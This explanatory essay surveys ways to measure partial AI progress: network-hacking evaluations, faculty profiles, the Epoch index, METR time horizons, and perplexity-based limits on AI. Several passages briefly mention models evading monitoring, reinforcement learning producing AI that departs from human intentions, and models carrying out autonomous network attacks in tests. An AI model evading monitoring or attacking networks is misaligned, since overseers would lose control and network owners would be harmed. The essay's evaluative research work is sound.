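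GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above zero on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, which also requires models to carry out long attacks from start to finish. On another set of tests, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and GPT-6 Astra scored 30% at the medium level, and both models failed every task at the top level.

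Someone who knew GPT-5.6 Sol's scores could have seen that it had much of the ability. But a score of 27% gave no reason to expect that the next model would take over Zero Energy every time. The two results are compatible because Irregular's scores are averages over tasks of varying difficulty, while Zero Energy is a single network, where a moderate improvement in ability can sharply raise the success rate.

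The contrast may also exaggerate how much the ability changed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The models might have done worse starting from outside the network, so the results don't show that they could have broken in unaided.

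AISI had also switched off the safeguards against hacking, and no security team was there to respond. Switching off safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the results don't show what the public version would do or whether an attack would succeed against active defenders.

Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to start some attempts outside the network and others from a foothold inside it, which would test breaking in separately from moving around afterwards. If a future model can do only one of these, evaluators will know which ability it lacks, even though its end-to-end score is still zero.

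## Which measures suit partial progress toward general ability?

The best measure depends on its purpose. A hacking test has a clear endpoint, so evaluators can count a model's steps towards it, but there is no agreed endpoint for general ability. Researchers instead mainly use four kinds of measure: profiles of separate mental faculties, a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and its error in predicting text. Profiles are best for finding a missing component. The other three are better for tracking how fast models improve overall, though they sometimes give different rates.

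### Would an unfinished general intelligence fail every test?

One argument implies that no test of partial progress can work. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) discusses why researchers could not agree on a test for being, say, halfway to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities a person has. People had proposed tests such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house or learning to play any video game. For each test, some researchers thought only a system close to AGI could pass, while others thought a program built for that test alone could.

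Their explanation runs as follows:

1. Human-level intelligence depends on several parts working together. If it needs ten, a system with eight works badly, and a system with six can hardly do anything.
2. For any given task, someone can build a specialised program that is much simpler than any six of those parts and does the task better than they do.
3. A specialised program will therefore beat an unfinished general system on every test, so the scores don't show who is closer to AGI.

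The second premise is the stronger one. Goertzel and Wigmore support it with their experience of building OpenCog, an AI system made of separate modules. A part that had to interact with many others took more effort to build than a similar part designed to run alone. They say that the number ten is only an illustration and that they have proved nothing. They conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about unimpressive intermediate results. However, if the argument is right, a team with six of the right parts and a team on a hopeless path could get the same scores, so neither could tell from its scores which it was.

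Language models are evidence against both premises. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. None of these models was close to general, but they became more useful as they improved, and the later ones beat specialised programs at many language tasks. One likely reason is that training adjusts the whole network at once instead of building it from separate parts, so its abilities can develop together and be useful before they are complete.

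The second premise still holds for some tasks. A pocket calculator was far better at multiplication than GPT-3, but it could only do arithmetic. In an email discussion that Goertzel added below the post, Russell Wallace suggested a single large test, made up of many different tasks, that no narrow program could pass. Goertzel replied that the winner would then depend on how the tasks were weighted.

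The argument works better for specific abilities that need many skills at once, such as taking over a computer network. Whether a partly capable system shows visible progress therefore depends on the ability.

### Profiles of separate faculties

If general ability has several parts, one way to measure partial progress is to test each part. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to do this, based on ten faculties drawn from research on human thinking. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several faculties together.

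Evaluators would test a system on many private tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample across the whole range. A serious weakness in any faculty would probably mean the system fails at some things most people can do.

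A profile shows which component is weak, so it can distinguish two systems with the same average. But percentiles don't reflect improvement below the level of the weakest person in the sample. If that person gets 40% of the memory questions right, a system that improves from 5% to 35% stays at the zeroth percentile. Evaluators could show this improvement by also reporting the raw scores.

The framework is also mostly a plan so far. Its published profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also accept that AI systems may have important abilities that people lack, which a list based on human psychology could miss. The ADeLe profiles described earlier have been more useful in practice, because researchers have used them to predict success on unfamiliar tasks.

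Burnell and colleagues add that tests of faculties can't replace end-to-end tests. A model might do well on all eight building blocks and still fail to combine them on a particular job. The two composite faculties cover some kinds of combination, but no list could cover them all.

### What a high average can hide

A high average score can hide a basic weakness. If a test has 20 equally weighted categories, a model that fails one completely can still score 95%.

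Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variations.

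| Score for the five best models | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in a family | 100% |
| Consistent success across a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Part of the drop in the last row comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

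The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. If a model that scored 97% followed this pattern, about 12 of its roughly 16 errors would involve vision, but the overall score would not show this. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

The 100% in the table means that these models got something right in every family, so their problem was unreliability more than a complete lack of ability. Reliability still matters for longer tasks, where even rare errors add up.

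Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five leading models had got it wrong in four tries and a wrong answer would look absurd. The results therefore show that these weaknesses exist, but not how often people would encounter them in ordinary use.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can track only part of a model's development, because weak models all score near the bottom and strong models all score near the top. On MMLU, the practical maximum is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. To cover a wider range of ability, the research group Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

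Its method assumes that each model has a single capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which sets how quickly scores rise. In its simplest form, the expected score is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *σ* is the S-shaped curve used earlier to predict scores from principal components. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, since benchmarks that some of them share link the rest. With a slope of 0.1, an easy and a hard benchmark would give these results:

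| Model's capability | Easy benchmark (*D* = 110) | Hard benchmark (*D* = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 50% | 2% |
| 130 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |

The combined scale can track improvement in both the weakest models, whose scores barely change on the hard benchmark, and the strongest, whose scores barely change on the easy one.

#### What is a point worth?

One objection to the index is that its units have no fixed meaning. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling those numbers and halving the slopes. The choice of scale also explains most of the difference between two figures for yearly progress. On the scale Epoch AI first described, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives Epoch AI's trend on the published index as 16.6 points a year.

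The scale is useful for comparing models and for checking whether progress has sped up. But the assumed S-curve determines whether a 10-point gain near the top represents as much progress as one near the bottom. No score on the index corresponds to general ability, so the index can't show that a model is, for example, 80% of the way there.

The more serious problem for detecting precursors is that the index reduces performance to one number, so a loss in one ability can hide a gain in another. Like the forecasts based on principal components, it also leaves out any ability that no benchmark requires. Epoch AI warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks without improving their general ability.

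However, the index can reveal a general acceleration. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The acceleration was a sign that more progress was coming, but it didn't show which abilities would come next.

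### The length of tasks

Unlike a point on the index, an hour of work is easy to understand. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR estimates it by fitting another S-curve:

chance of success = *σ*(*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human would need, *H* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 5 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 40-hour tasks. A rising horizon can therefore indicate that the model is getting closer to handling week-long tasks, even while it still fails most of them.

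Anthropic, in a passage that the website Ftrain reposted, cites METR's estimate of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't the time the model spent working. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR also tests models without human help or real consequences, whereas ordinary users interrupt the model and it stops to ask questions.

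Longer horizons are harder to estimate because testers need long tasks that models don't yet reliably complete. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) cites a November 2026 METR update whose title describes AI abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". The AI Security Institute had the same trouble with its hacking tasks, which the best models completed too often for it to calculate their horizons.

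A second problem is that short and long tasks differ in more than length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as searching the web, while the long ones need specialist knowledge, such as how to program machine learning systems. As with GLM-5.2 on the 32-step network, a model may fail a long task because it lacks the knowledge or because it can't keep working for that long. To separate the two causes, testers would need long tasks that require little knowledge and short tasks that require a lot.

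### Prediction error as a yardstick

The last measure doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Perplexity is the usual way to express how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th of *n* tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.77. The average loss, also called the log-perplexity, is 1.39, so the perplexity is *e*^1.39, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

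Programs that predict text well can also compress it better, because they need to store less information. In 2011, a commenter asked Goertzel why a prize for compressing text wouldn't be a good measure of progress towards AGI. Goertzel answered that small gains could come from minor technical changes, that large gains would be extremely hard, and that there might be no feasible progress in between. Language models have since made a great deal of this intermediate progress.

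*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) relies on the same link between prediction and compression. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most modern AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. To support using perplexity as a shared measure, he published figures that OpenAI had previously kept private.

#### A flat line and then a steep one

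In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), with a colleague at METR, analysed log-perplexity figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on program code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, and both the Epoch index and METR's time horizon began to rise faster. Perplexity reflected almost none of this, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to detect precursors.

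The opposite happened in 2026, when perplexity showed a sharp break but the capability indices did not. According to Techkoll, METR researchers hypothesize that this happened because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. Perplexity measures prediction without these extra tokens, so it would not reflect this difference.

The steep fall may also not continue. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that several delayed improvements then arrived together. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

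#### Lower perplexity, worse answers

Two equally able models can also differ in perplexity because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose both give a certain word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on the word is 4. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity per token is 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look better at prediction than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem.

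A harder problem is that better perplexity doesn't always mean more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a more confident model can win on perplexity while being less accurate. Imagine two models that must each produce ten tokens, and always choose the token they consider most likely:

| | Probability given to the right token | Tokens right | Perplexity |
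|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 51% every time | 10 of 10 | 1.96 |
| Confident model | 95% nine times, 10% once | 9 of 10 | 1.32 |

The confident model has much lower perplexity because its one weak point has little effect on the average, but it would fail any task that needs all ten tokens.

A single perplexity average over all text can also hide a missing component. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) therefore created Paloma, which measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and program code. These separate measurements can show when a model improves on one kind and not another, but someone still has to work out what that means for its abilities.

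### The dispute over limits on AI

In late 2026, the debate over perplexity turned to policy. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki's prediction that more transformative abilities would appear once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reached about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki did not know which abilities these would be, and added that "we may not be testing for them today". Developers should therefore agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after making specified progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

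On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies obeyed it.

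Unusually for a precursor test, this would need no list of dangerous abilities, which is useful when the most worrying ones may be those nobody has thought of. But it relies on new abilities arriving mainly through better prediction, and nobody knows which ability appears at which value of the measure. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as pointing out that no one had predicted this link for the existing models either.

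Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought loss had three serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) sets them out.

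**It misses reinforcement learning.** Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch index. The loss values below come from another Chinese summary, by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
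| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

**It is easy to game.** A developer could change the training so that a model's loss looked worse while its abilities stayed the same. As an extreme case, Ivanov imagines a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be very capable. Much smaller changes would be enough. If a model gave one harmless token in every 1,000 a probability of about one in 500 million, its average loss would rise by about 0.02, nearly as much as OpenAI's models improved in a year before 2026.

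A limit that covered only pretraining could encourage riskier training, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but each needs its own test, which would have the same weaknesses as other benchmarks.

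Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave unaffected. Using 19 downloadable reasoning models, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models. A limit would therefore have left about 52% of the progress unaffected, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Measuring perplexity on web text instead of code made little difference.

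If the result carries over to the leading private models, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that the result does carry over, especially because developers would have a strong reason to improve everything else under a limit. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game by accident than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. The evidence most clearly supports Kaplan's first objection. Perplexity helps track one source of new abilities, but it is a poor measure of how close a finished model is to any of them.

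### Trying the measures on known precursors

A fair test of a measure is whether it would have detected a known precursor before the target ability appeared. Nobody has run all four measures on the models in the examples below, so most entries are inferences from what each measure counts.

| Known precursor | Faculty profile | Epoch index | Time horizon | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps completed on the 32-step network before the first takeover | Partly, through planning and problem solving | Only as a general rise | Yes, but similar task lengths rose faster than forecast | No known value to watch for |
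| Checking and backtracking in Qwen before it learned Countdown | Possibly, under metacognition | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unknown |
| A previous-token head before a small model learned to copy | No | No | No | Mostly as copying began |
| Higher weight decay, which made a model learn more from fine-tuning | No | No | No | Pointed the wrong way |

The first row is the easiest case, because the precursors were components that affected the models' behaviour. The second is harder because Qwen's habits barely changed its score at first. An index built from right and wrong answers would probably have missed those habits. A profile could have detected them, but only if the metacognition tests recorded whether a model checked its work as well as whether its answer was right.

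Howe's alarm based on training loss gave a median warning of just 50 steps for the previous-token head. Perplexity is a worse measure in the weight-decay case, because the model with the lowest loss learned less from fine-tuning.

None of the four measures is designed to detect an enabling change, because they all test what a system can do now. Burnell and colleagues' framework comes closest, because it includes learning as a faculty. A test of learning could give a system an unfamiliar task and material to study, then measure how much it improved. That would show a general ability to learn, but not necessarily how quickly further training would teach the system a particular skill.

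Richard Loosemore suggested in the comments on Goertzel and Wigmore's post that anyone who claims a system can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen should also have to show how it learned to, starting from simpler skills. Goertzel replied that a developer could cheat by building in the finished ability and programming the system to reveal it in stages. An evaluator with access to saved checkpoints could guard against this by choosing a task after the checkpoints were saved, then training copies of them on it.
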